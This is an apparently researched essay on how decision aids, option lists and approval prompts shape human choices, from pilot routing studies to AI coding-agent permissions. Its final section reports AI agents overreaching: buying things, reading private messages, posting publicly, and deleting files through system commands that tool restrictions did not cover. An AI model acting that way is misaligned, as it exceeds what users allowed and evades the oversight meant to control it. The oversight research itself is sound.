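Suggestions don't always make people search less. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes of more than one type, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the constraint group. So at least three of the four automatic-group pilots who accepted the poor route had considered another type in detail. One of the four told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer a western route to the one he had selected. Although he had complete influence over the outcome, it was a poor fit by his own later judgement.

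Unlike the school board in the agenda-setter model, the planning program had nothing to gain from sending anyone east. A proposal can lead people away from what they want even when nobody designed it to.

People can also make this mistake without a computer's suggestion. The one sketcher who took the eastern route chose it leg by leg, asking at each navigation point which next leg was farther from the nearest storm. Each answer was sensible, but he never compared east with west as a whole, and he too said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another sketcher went around the entire storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The pilots made the hasty rejections themselves, and the automatic suggestion gave them something to fall back on afterwards.

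### Why missing options are hard to notice

In the flight experiments, the map showed the empty space where a western route could go. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a display without such a clue. They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition and so on, and a final branch for all other problems. The participants estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

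Some participants saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes then belonged under "other problems", which should have raised that branch's share from about 8% to about 47%, but the participants put it at about 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

The gap may come partly from loose categories, since someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor could reasonably put it under "battery". The participants were also only estimating percentages, and might have searched harder if they had needed to get a car running. Still, the diagram had a labelled branch for everything it left out, which is more of a reminder than most menus provide.

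The storage assistant that offers 8, 9 or 12 terabytes is closer to this diagram than to the flight map, because its list doesn't show the sizes in between or below. A customer who knows they want 5 terabytes will notice the omission, but one who is still deciding may assume the listed sizes are the only ones available. The fault-tree result suggests that a "something else" button wouldn't help that customer much, although Fischhoff and colleagues didn't test menus of actions.

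### An aid that only checked the pilot's plan

If suggestions cause these problems, a designer might have the person write the plan and the computer only check it. Pritchett (2001), in *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, describes a test in which this arrangement did badly.

Twelve airline pilots each planned and flew an approach to an airport after six simulated emergencies, two with each of three sets of tools. The first set had only paper charts and a circular slide rule. The second added a computer aid that predicted the flight path from a plan the pilot typed in and marked any part where the aircraft would exceed its limits. The third had the same aid with a complete plan already loaded, which the pilot could accept, change or delete. Pilots had 15 minutes to plan before they took over the controls.

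Pilots took longer to land with the check-only aid than with either of the other tools. They also rated the workload of planning with it higher on all six scales of a standard questionnaire. The plans they built with it were on average a minute and a half longer than the ready-made ones, so a pilot could lose time by following one. When the pilots compared the tools in pairs, the aid with a ready-made plan received 68% of the overall preference, paper charts 21% and the check-only aid 11%.

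A plan of this kind is hard to write because its parts depend on one another. If the pilot descends faster, the aircraft may pick up speed, which widens the next turn and changes where it meets the final approach. The ready-made plans contained 13 or 14 actions, each with its own trigger, such as passing a certain point. Pilots entered actions on a small keypad that they found cumbersome and sometimes confusing. Pritchett acknowledges that these interface problems may have made the idea of a check-only aid look worse than it is.

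She concludes that such an aid must be able to suggest plans to be usable in an emergency. The results also support the narrower claim that a checking tool can be worse than no tool. They don't show that suggestions are better than no tool, because landing times with the ready-made plan didn't differ significantly from those with paper charts. In 6 of the 72 flights the pilot failed to get onto a stable approach, and in five of these the pilot wasn't using the aid as the main reference. This may favour the aid, but six cases are too few to analyse.

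Pritchett's study, which makes the best case for suggestions, also contains a small example of the problem in Case 3. In one emergency, the aid had a false model of the damaged aircraft. The plane turned poorly to the left, but the aid showed the opposite. Four pilots appeared to follow the aid's plan, and three of them overshot the line to the runway. Two of the eight who didn't follow it also overshot. Following the faulty plan and overshooting added an average of about three minutes and 12 nautical miles.

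### When suggestions help and when they mislead

The two experiments seem to conflict. Layton's sketchers and Pritchett's pilots with the check-only aid both wrote their own plans, and the computer worked out the consequences. This arrangement produced the fewest poor routes in Case 3 but the slowest landings in the emergencies.

One difference is how much effort an adequate plan takes. A sketcher clicked a few points on a map, and the computer filled in the altitudes. Pritchett's pilots had to type in a chain of actions that affected one another, in limited time. When writing a plan is that hard, completing it leaves people little attention for considering whether a different plan would be better. In Case 2, a milder example, the sketchers had trouble finding the efficient route among many. Suggestions should help most in such cases, if the computer's picture of the situation is accurate.

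When that picture is wrong, the result depends on whether the person can detect the error from another source. Another experiment in Pritchett's report tested twelve Army helicopter pilots with an experimental warning display. In the final scenario, the first engine was losing power and the second was keeping the aircraft in the air. The display identified the second engine as the faulty one and directed the pilot to shut it down. The other instruments contradicted this, and all the pilots had handled a similar fault correctly earlier in the session. Five ignored the display and responded correctly. Four shut down the good engine and crashed. The other three began to follow the display but stopped, and two of them recovered fully.

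Even evidence in plain view helped only some of them. In Case 3 the evidence was harder to find, because the forecast on the map was the source of the error.

Layton's figures can be used for a rough estimate of how often the computer can be wrong before its suggestions do more harm than good. In Case 2, four of ten sketchers lost 8 minutes each, an average of 3.2 minutes across all ten, while the automatic group lost none. In Case 3, the automatic group's rate of taking the poor route was 30 percentage points higher. If one reroute in a hundred resembles Case 3 and the rest resemble Case 2, automatic suggestions do more good than harm unless taking a poor route is at least as bad as a delay of about 18 hours. If one in ten resembles Case 3, that threshold falls to about an hour and a half.

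With ten pilots in each group, these numbers are far too uncertain for a real decision, and the 30-point difference might be due to chance. But the calculation shows how a tool can save time on almost every flight and still do more harm than good, because flying into a severe storm can be much worse than losing an hour and a half.

Timing probably matters too. The automatic version displayed its route before the pilot had formed any view. A newer routing program called Flyways alerts dispatchers while they are already planning a route, so they have something of their own to compare with its suggestion. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to the magazine Aerospace America, though an acceptance rate can't show whether they accepted the right ones. Combining human and machine options doesn't always help. Endsley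 and Kaber found that people performed worse when options came from both together than when they came from either alone.

All this assumes that everyone agrees on which option is better. In Case 4 the northern route was 3 minutes faster, but it passed the storm on the side the storm was moving toward. Ten of the 30 pilots preferred to go south, and Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. For those ten, the computer left out the better option by proposing the shortest route, even though nothing was wrong with its model of the weather.

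Pritchett found that the same pilot's preferences can also change with the situation. Pilots exceeded the wing-flap speed limits more often when there was smoke in the cabin or a passenger was seriously ill than when the aircraft itself was damaged. The ready-made plans always stayed within those limits, so they left out the faster approaches that some pilots wanted. But four of the six failed approaches came from steep, hurried descents in the smoke and medical emergencies. Pilots who rejected the cautious plan were following their own priorities, and sometimes landed later as a result.

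## How many options the machine should offer

Showing fewer options can lead to better outcomes, as long as most of the options the machine removes are bad. People sometimes pick a bad option, and they can't pick one that the machine has already removed. Showing more options makes it less likely that the best action is left out, and the formula for picking the best of several random draws seems to support doing so, but it assumes a person who always recognises the best option.

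### Keeping only the options near the best

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method for tasks that involve a series of decisions. An AI agent first scores every possible action. A program then rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and keeps every action whose score is within a margin, ε, of the best. The person must pick one of the remaining actions.

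Suppose five patches of forest are burning and the person can put out one of them. For each choice, the AI estimates how many more patches will burn.

| Patch put out | Estimated further losses | Rescaled score | With ε = 0.10 | With ε = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 | Kept | Kept |
| B | 21 | 0.95 | Kept | Kept |
| C | 22.2 | 0.89 | Kept about a third of the time | Kept |
| D | 28 | 0.60 | Removed | Kept |
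| E | 40 | 0.00 | Removed | Removed |

Patch C misses the narrower margin by 0.01, but the program sometimes keeps it because every score except the top one gets a small random boost. In the experiment, the boost was large enough to keep C about a third of the time.

The boost makes the method easier to tune. C's chance of being in the set rises gradually with the margin, and so does its effect on the person's average result. Without the boost, C would never be in the set at a margin of 0.109 and would always be in it at 0.111. A designer who tests one margin therefore also learns about nearby margins. Straitouri and colleagues use this in a search that divides the range of margins into intervals and tests the middle of each. The search drops the intervals that do much worse than the best one, then splits the rest and tests them with more games.

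At ε = 1 the person can take any action. At ε = 0 they can take only the top action and any that almost tie with it. Straitouri and colleagues call ε the level of human agency, but it sets how much influence the person has, not how much control they feel.

The number of options can vary even when the margin is fixed. The person may see ten actions if the AI's scores are close together, or only one if that action is far ahead. The set also depends on how bad the worst action is. If putting out patch E led to 80 further losses instead of 40, the rescaled scores of the other patches would all move closer to 1. C would then be in the set every time at a margin of 0.10, even though its own estimate hadn't changed.

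### The wildfire experiment

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method with a game on a ten-by-ten map of forest. On each turn the player puts out one burning patch, and the fire then spreads randomly to neighbouring patches, more easily where there are more trees. A patch that the player doesn't put out burns for three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the player scores one point for every healthy patch left. The screen faded the burning patches outside the action set, and players couldn't select them.

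The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, gave them a short tutorial and had each play ten games. Each participant played with several margins, and the researchers collected about 400 games at each margin. The AI had trained on 150,000 games.

Players did best with a margin of about 0.08 to 0.12. At the best margin, they scored 29.65% higher than people who could choose any burning patch and 2.31% higher than the AI alone. The score is roughly the number of patches lost, counted as a negative, so if a player with free choice lost 50 patches, a player with the narrowed set would lose about 35 and the AI alone about 36.

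Nearly all of the improvement over free choice came from the AI. Alone, it would have cut the free player's losses by about 28%, and the person's choices within the set added less than two percentage points. Still, letting a weaker player influence a stronger player's moves could easily have made the result worse. It probably didn't because the narrowed set left people only the decisions where the AI rated the options as close. The AI's ranking is a weak guide in those decisions, so a person can improve on it even if they would do much worse choosing from the whole map.

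The 2.31% advantage may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same games to find the best margin and to measure its advantage, and the highest of several dozen noisy averages tends to exceed its true value. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since players beat the AI at several margins and the difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the games with margins from 0.08 to 0.12.

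Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy task. They used the same margin throughout a game, although a margin that changed with the situation might work better. The method scores separate actions, so it can't narrow joystick movements unless a designer first divides them into steps. The study measured how well people played, not whether they felt in control. The players were beginners, and experienced firefighters might do better with a wider set of actions.

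The player and the AI saw the same map in the game, but in many real tasks the person knows something the machine doesn't, which is one reason to involve a person at all. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. Such knowledge lets the person contribute more, but it also makes the machine more likely to remove the action they should take. In the example above, a player who knew that a village lay behind patch D couldn't have protected it at a margin of 0.10.

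### Prediction sets

The method grew out of earlier work, partly by the same researchers, on tasks in which an expert assigns something to a category. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes a program that shows the expert a list of possible labels, called a prediction set, and requires them to choose one.

Suppose a doctor has to decide which of ten skin conditions a photograph shows. In conformal prediction, the designer first runs an image classifier on photographs with known diagnoses and records the score it gives the correct label for each. The designer then sets a cut-off that, say, 95% of those scores pass. For a new photograph, the doctor sees every label that scores above the cut-off, which may be one label for an easy case and five for a difficult one. If the new photographs resemble the old ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the right answer.

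A designer can shorten the lists by letting a smaller share of them contain the correct label. The doctor then has fewer labels to confuse, but is certain to be wrong whenever the correct one is missing, which happens more often. The doctor's accuracy is the share of lists that contain the correct label multiplied by how often the doctor picks it from those lists. A doctor who is right 80% of the time without help gains from 95% lists only if they pick the correct label more than 84% of the time when the list contains it. With 99% lists they need only 81%, but those lists are longer, so finding the label is harder.

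The more common design shows a single suggested label and lets the expert ignore it. This helps only if the expert can tell when the machine is likely to be right, which people often can't. With a prediction set, the expert must choose from the machine's list of labels, so they don't have to judge when to trust it.

The evidence for the first version was limited. According to the follow-up, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), the first version relied on a simplified model of how experts choose, both to find the best lists and to evaluate them. In the wildfire study, real people chose from the sets. A move in that game has no single correct label, so the researchers replaced the 95% target and chose the margin based on how the games turned out.

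### A full list, three options or one

Most software that recommends actions lets people do something else. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested how the length of the list matters under those conditions. Their participants looked at a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the four kinds of help that the experiment compared:

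- a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, but no ranking
- a ranked list of all possible pairings
- the top three pairings
- the single best pairing

The recommendations were correct 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When they were correct, every kind of help made decisions more accurate. The single recommendation helped most, followed by the top three, the full ranking, and the unranked list. Correct recommendations also made people decide faster.

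When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three ranked forms, but not with the unranked list. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises the same experiment and adds that the single recommendation was the most harmful.

The full ranked list showed participants the right pairing, as the unranked list did, but a wrong ranking led them away from it. This suggests that the order of a list can mislead people even when the list leaves nothing out. Adding more options below a bad recommendation may therefore do little to protect people from it.

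Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people given the unranked list keep looking at the underlying facts because they still have to work out how good each pairing is. They suggest that people given a ranking don't have to do this, and may also stop thinking of alternatives. Crocoll and Coury (1990) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on identifying aircraft for air defence. Imperfect advice did more harm when given as a recommendation than when given as information about the target's status.

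But Manzey and colleagues found similar levels of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, with three aids that automated different amounts of the work. They had expected more bias with the more automated aids. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, some without help and the rest with one of the aids. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the repairs, and the third carried out the repairs if the student agreed.

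The two results may fit together, because Manzey's least automated aid still chose one specific fault from the possible explanations, while the unranked list in the battlefield experiment left the choice to the person. In a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe, an aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail but left the response to them. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and worse still if it also recommended a response. Information seems to be safer than advice only if the machine hasn't already answered the main question.

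In the battlefield experiment, wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had more reason to rely on it. The more reliable aid could still have been the better one, because it gave wrong advice less often. An aid that is right 80% of the time increases the number of correct decisions as long as its wrong advice lowers accuracy by less than four times as much as its right advice raises it. For an aid that is right 60% of the time, the limit is one and a half times.

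### More plans than anyone can read

The US Air Force has tested software that produces far more options than a person could. Its experiment series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), began in April 2025 with a two-week event in Las Vegas. In the second experiment, that August, staff and software each had to plan strikes on a list of targets, using only the aircraft and weapons they were assigned. Military planners call such a plan a course of action.

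The figures for the second experiment come from the US Department of War and from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense (2025). The figures for the third come from the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Experiment | Measure | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2 | Quality | | About as accurate as people; 70% of recommendations valid in one case |
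| DASH 3 | Speed | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3 | Viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best system |

After DASH 2, Claude told reporters that not all of the software's plans would work. The Department of War says a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%. If so, the fault was easy to fix, but one such fault can affect a large share of the list.

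The DASH 3 result is impressive, but it compares the best software with typical human performance. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force, which ran the experiment, also judged the plans. The speed figures don't quite agree. The Test Center says the software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods, but cutting the time from 19 minutes to less than a minute would make it about 95% faster. The two figures may refer to different tasks.

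A viable plan also isn't necessarily the one a commander would want. Two plans might both reach the target with enough fuel but differ in how much danger they pose to the crew or to people on the ground. The percentages describe the options on the list, so they can't show whether a person would choose well.

Choosing well is much harder when the list is long. In DASH 2, two companies' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who took a minute to review each one would need five hours for a single problem and 100 hours for one company's full set. If 70% of the 300 solutions to a problem were valid, the commander would still have 90 invalid ones to rule out.

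A commander with little time would read only a few of the 300 plans, say four. If those four were picked at random, the other 296 would add nothing to the choice. If the software sorted the plans and the commander read the top four, the software would do most of the selecting, because a choice among 300 equally likely plans carries about 8.2 bits and the commander would supply at most 2 of them. The top four might also be nearly the same plan with different take-off times.

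The extra plans are still useful to someone who knows what to look for. A commander who wants to avoid flying over a town could filter the 300 plans and might find twenty that avoid it, while a list of three might contain none. The commander then controls the outcome mainly by choosing the filter.

Commanders could also carry out several of the options at once. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the output lets commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", a kill chain being the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The plans would then no longer all be alternatives, and the commander would approve many of them with even less time to consider each. Claude was more cautious, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he stressed the need for "a human to decide this is the right thing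 to do", though that decision means little if nobody has had time to read the plan.

### What people lose when they can't leave the list

The wildfire players did better partly because they couldn't overrule the AI when it was right, but the same restriction would have kept them from correcting it if it had been wrong.

In Pritchett's helicopter experiment, five of the twelve pilots ignored a display that wrongly recommended shutting down the good engine. If the aircraft had accepted only the recommended action, those five would have lost that engine too. Offering every option that scores within a set margin of the top one gives little protection against such errors, because when the machine scores a wrong action far above the rest, the person sees few of the alternatives they need.

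But the freedom to overrule a machine helps little if people use it badly. Suppose the machine's first choice is right in 95 cases out of 100. If a person overrules it in 10% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong, they make 9.5 mistakes and prevent 2. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is better to make the person follow the machine. If the mistakes they prevent are more than about five times as bad as the ones they make, it is better to let them overrule it.

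An average score can hide this difference if the worst mistakes are rare. A failure that never occurred in 400 games could still happen about once in 130 games. Straitouri and colleagues recommend extending their method to account for safety and fairness before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions.

The best margin also depends on the goal the designer set. In the game, every healthy patch was worth one point. A player who cared most about saving one corner of the forest might have preferred a wider set of options, even if it meant a lower score.

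A designer could keep the narrow list and add a button that brings back the other actions. People could then act on information the machine lacks, but they would again have to judge when to trust the machine, which the forced choice was meant to spare them.

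## Approving or rejecting a single proposed action

An approval prompt shows one action, so the person can recognise and refuse a bad proposal but can't pick a better one. Experiments with airline pilots, ordinary computer users and paid software testers suggest that people often approve bad proposals, and that they start doing so well before they have had time to get tired.

### What a yes-or-no decision requires

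Coding agents, programs that write and run software on someone's computer, often ask before they run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script that usually installs something, as an example of a request that looks routine but gives the user almost no information, because the script can contain any code. To judge the request, the user would have to open the script and read it, which takes far longer than clicking "allow".

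The person needs a readable account of what the action will do and enough time to read it. They also need to know what will happen if they refuse. In the school-budget example, rejecting the proposal left the old budget in place. Rejecting an agent's proposed action might end the task, or the agent might look for another way to do the same thing. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them. In 77 of these, a restriction covered the agent's built-in tools but not the ordinary system commands it could run instead. Refusing one deletion command therefore may not prevent the deletion.

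The machine must also do what the person approved and nothing more. In one prompt from the same study, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed replacing a word in a single file. One of the available answers approved the edit and also let Codex use the same editing command from then on without asking. A user who picks that answer to fix one word has also approved edits to files they haven't seen.

### When silence counts as consent

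A veto requires all of this, and the person also has to be watching, because the action runs if they do nothing. Suppose a reviewer is away for 30% of proposals and catches half of the harmful ones they look at. With approval, proposals wait for the reviewer, so half of the harmful ones go through. With a veto, 65% of the harmful ones go through, made up of the 30% that arrive while the reviewer is away and half of the rest. But approval also delays every harmless action. A veto is easier to defend when waiting is dangerous or when the person can undo the action afterwards.

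People don't always use terms like "consent" and "veto" in the same way. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people each worked with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers, and each soldier had to be labeled as friendly, enemy or not a target. In the "advice" version, the drone suggested a label and the person entered one. In the "consent" version, the drone's label was already selected, and the person confirmed or changed it. In the "veto" version, the drone entered the label itself, and the person could change it later.

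That last arrangement has no countdown, and Rebensky and colleagues place it at level 7 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale, where the machine acts and then informs the person. This works for a mark on a map, because the person can correct it. If the machine fired at the target instead of marking it, the person would have no veto, because they could not undo the shot.

The consent version also makes it quicker to agree with the drone than to disagree, because a person who disagrees has to change the label before confirming. Many approval prompts have the same bias, since approving lets the work continue and rejecting usually means explaining what to do instead.

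There is some evidence that approval is still a good compromise. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier drone research in which performance improved more when the agent asked for consent than under either fully manual or fully autonomous control. They suggest that manual control did not reduce the operator's workload, and that full autonomy left operators too far removed from the task.

### Pilots who approved flawed proposals

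In aviation, researchers call approval "management by consent". Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested it with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. They asked each pilot to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Every descent contained a different conflict for the pilot to find, either incompatible goals within the clearance or the aircraft's automation carrying out a sound clearance incorrectly.

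The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop what the automation proposed. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance. They were most likely to miss a fault when the automation did more than they expected.

According to Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, pilots of highly automated aircraft tend not to scan all their instruments, but look at the ones that should change to confirm that they have. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers delete every altitude restriction on the descent, because a change of runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the original, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. The pilot confirms that the new runway appears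 on the display, but nothing prompts them to check whether anything has disappeared.

People can miss an error even when the information that reveals it is on the screen. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, also examined display format (graphics or text), time pressure and the type of conflict.

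Convenience can make the problem worse. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, one system loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, some were slow to respond or tried to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Entering the altitude by hand had probably made pilots compare it with their own, much as sketching a route made Layton's pilots look closely at the storm.

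#### More time and more explanation

Evidence is mixed on whether giving people more time helps them catch errors. The 1999 study found that time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to detect problems. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which people judged faces with the help of a recognition system that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy by about 44% under high time pressure, 45% under medium and 31% under low. The differences between these conditions were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even with the most time, most participants failed to overturn the system's errors.

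Giving people more explanation doesn't reliably help either. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed 75.3% of an aid's correct recommendations to manoeuvre left or right and 56.6% of its wrong ones, so they noticed some of the errors. They followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations when the aid was designed to be more transparent and 51.3% when it wasn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the added transparency helped people catch errors.

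### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People also refuse good proposals. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, studied this with 16 professional air traffic controllers. The controllers first solved simulated conflicts, in which aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Later they saw the same conflicts again, disguised so that they wouldn't recognise them, along with a solution that appeared to come from a computer. The solution was sometimes the controller's own and sometimes a different one.

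The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. So a person is more likely to approve a proposal that matches what they would have done.

But controllers sometimes rejected their own solutions when they thought a machine had produced them. In a follow-up with 14 controllers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn considered three possible reasons. Controllers might not solve the same problem the same way twice, they might be biased against advice from a machine, or the way the display presented a solution might affect whether they accepted it.

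Each reason would give a refusal a different meaning. If controllers are inconsistent, a refusal is weak evidence of the proposal's quality, because the same person might have accepted it an hour earlier. If they are biased against machines, better proposals won't fully solve the problem. A designer who counts refusals to judge a machine's proposals could be measuring inconsistency or bias instead.

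The replays also show a limit of approval as a safety check. If a machine learns to propose exactly what its user would have done, the user will agree quickly, but the proposals will contain the user's own mistakes, which the user will have trouble noticing.

### Rules that send the decision back to the user

Users could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what an AI agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping.

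The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight run automatically and sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the last group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

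| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the user saw a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. Of the 245 overreaching actions in their group, 148 went ahead. Only 15 of these ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Users approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

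This happened because most of the rules didn't decide anything in advance. Of the 140 rules the 35 participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Even for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked every case of overreach without blocking any required action, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When they wrote the rule, they couldn't have known how well "never" would work, so "ask" may have seemed the cautious choice.

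It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. The 67% excludes people who had chosen "never" for a category, and those people might have refused more often if asked. But the gap is still about 20 percentage points in the bottom row of the table, which counts every participant and every overreaching action.

Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. People with rules took about 9 seconds per prompt. Those who had to approve or reject every action took about 8, although their prompts included harmless ones, which should have been quicker. Perhaps people who wrote rules felt they had already dealt with the risky cases, but the experiment can't show this.

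Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 rule-writers who got a prompt for it approved it. Leaving out the call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains. Participants also approved some overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants with an "ask" rule got prompts for such actions in 56 cases and approved 24 of them, though some may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context.

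The experiment has weaknesses, since nobody's real money or messages were at risk and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra rule-writers after the initial random assignment. The original sample had only 16 rule-writers, but the gap between them and the people who approved everything was slightly larger there. The difference between the rule-writers and the group with the model reviewer was less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

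### How often users of coding agents say yes

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%.

Neither figure shows that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred were harmful. Determining whether users read the commands requires knowing which ones they should have refused.

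Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment and didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews each command instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

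The testers caught only six commands that the model missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943, raising the share blocked from 89.0% with the model alone to 89.6%. The testers could have stopped every one of these commands, but their decisions would have changed the outcome very little once the model was also checking.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Real mistakes by agents may also be harder for a model to recognise than planted ones. In the earlier post, Anthropic reports that a previous version of the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond what the user had authorised. It also concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

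It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their mode, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A plan probably gives them more to judge than a single command does, and they may know better what they want from it. But users can also reject a plan to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't show that they are better at spotting dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

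#### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that stopping to approve things defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

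About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it depends on the request looking unusual, and `python3 setup.py` looks routine. Olson and Sarter's pilots had the most trouble when the automation did something extra that they hadn't expected.

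The volunteers, whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media, were describing their own habits, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than 47.7%. Salerno and colleagues likewise think that the third who admitted to becoming less careful is an underestimate.

#### When things go wrong

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run actions without asking, often in what users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. These add up to 111, so six reports must involve both problems.

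So in most of these 105 cases, the user saw no prompt and couldn't have misjudged one. Turning off the prompts seems to be common. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

The reports can't be used to estimate how risky this is, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing goes wrong, and 83 of the 290 reports describe flaws with no demonstrated harm. The user was also rarely the only cause. Errors by the AI model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, and failures in the software that runs the agent's commands and is supposed to restrict them contributed in 218.

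### Three hundred prompts a day

Someone who spends 20 seconds on each of 300 prompts a day will spend 100 minutes on approvals. At the 9 seconds that Yan's rule-writers took, it would be 45 minutes. At two seconds it would be ten minutes, but two seconds is barely enough to read a short command, let alone the script it runs. These totals exclude the time needed to return to the interrupted task. The commander with 300 strike plans for each problem in the Air Force's experiments had the same difficulty.

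The benefit may also be small. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a person who takes 20 seconds over each command will read for about five and a half hours for each harmful one. If they catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, each catch will take about 41 hours of reading. That could be worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's main database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file.

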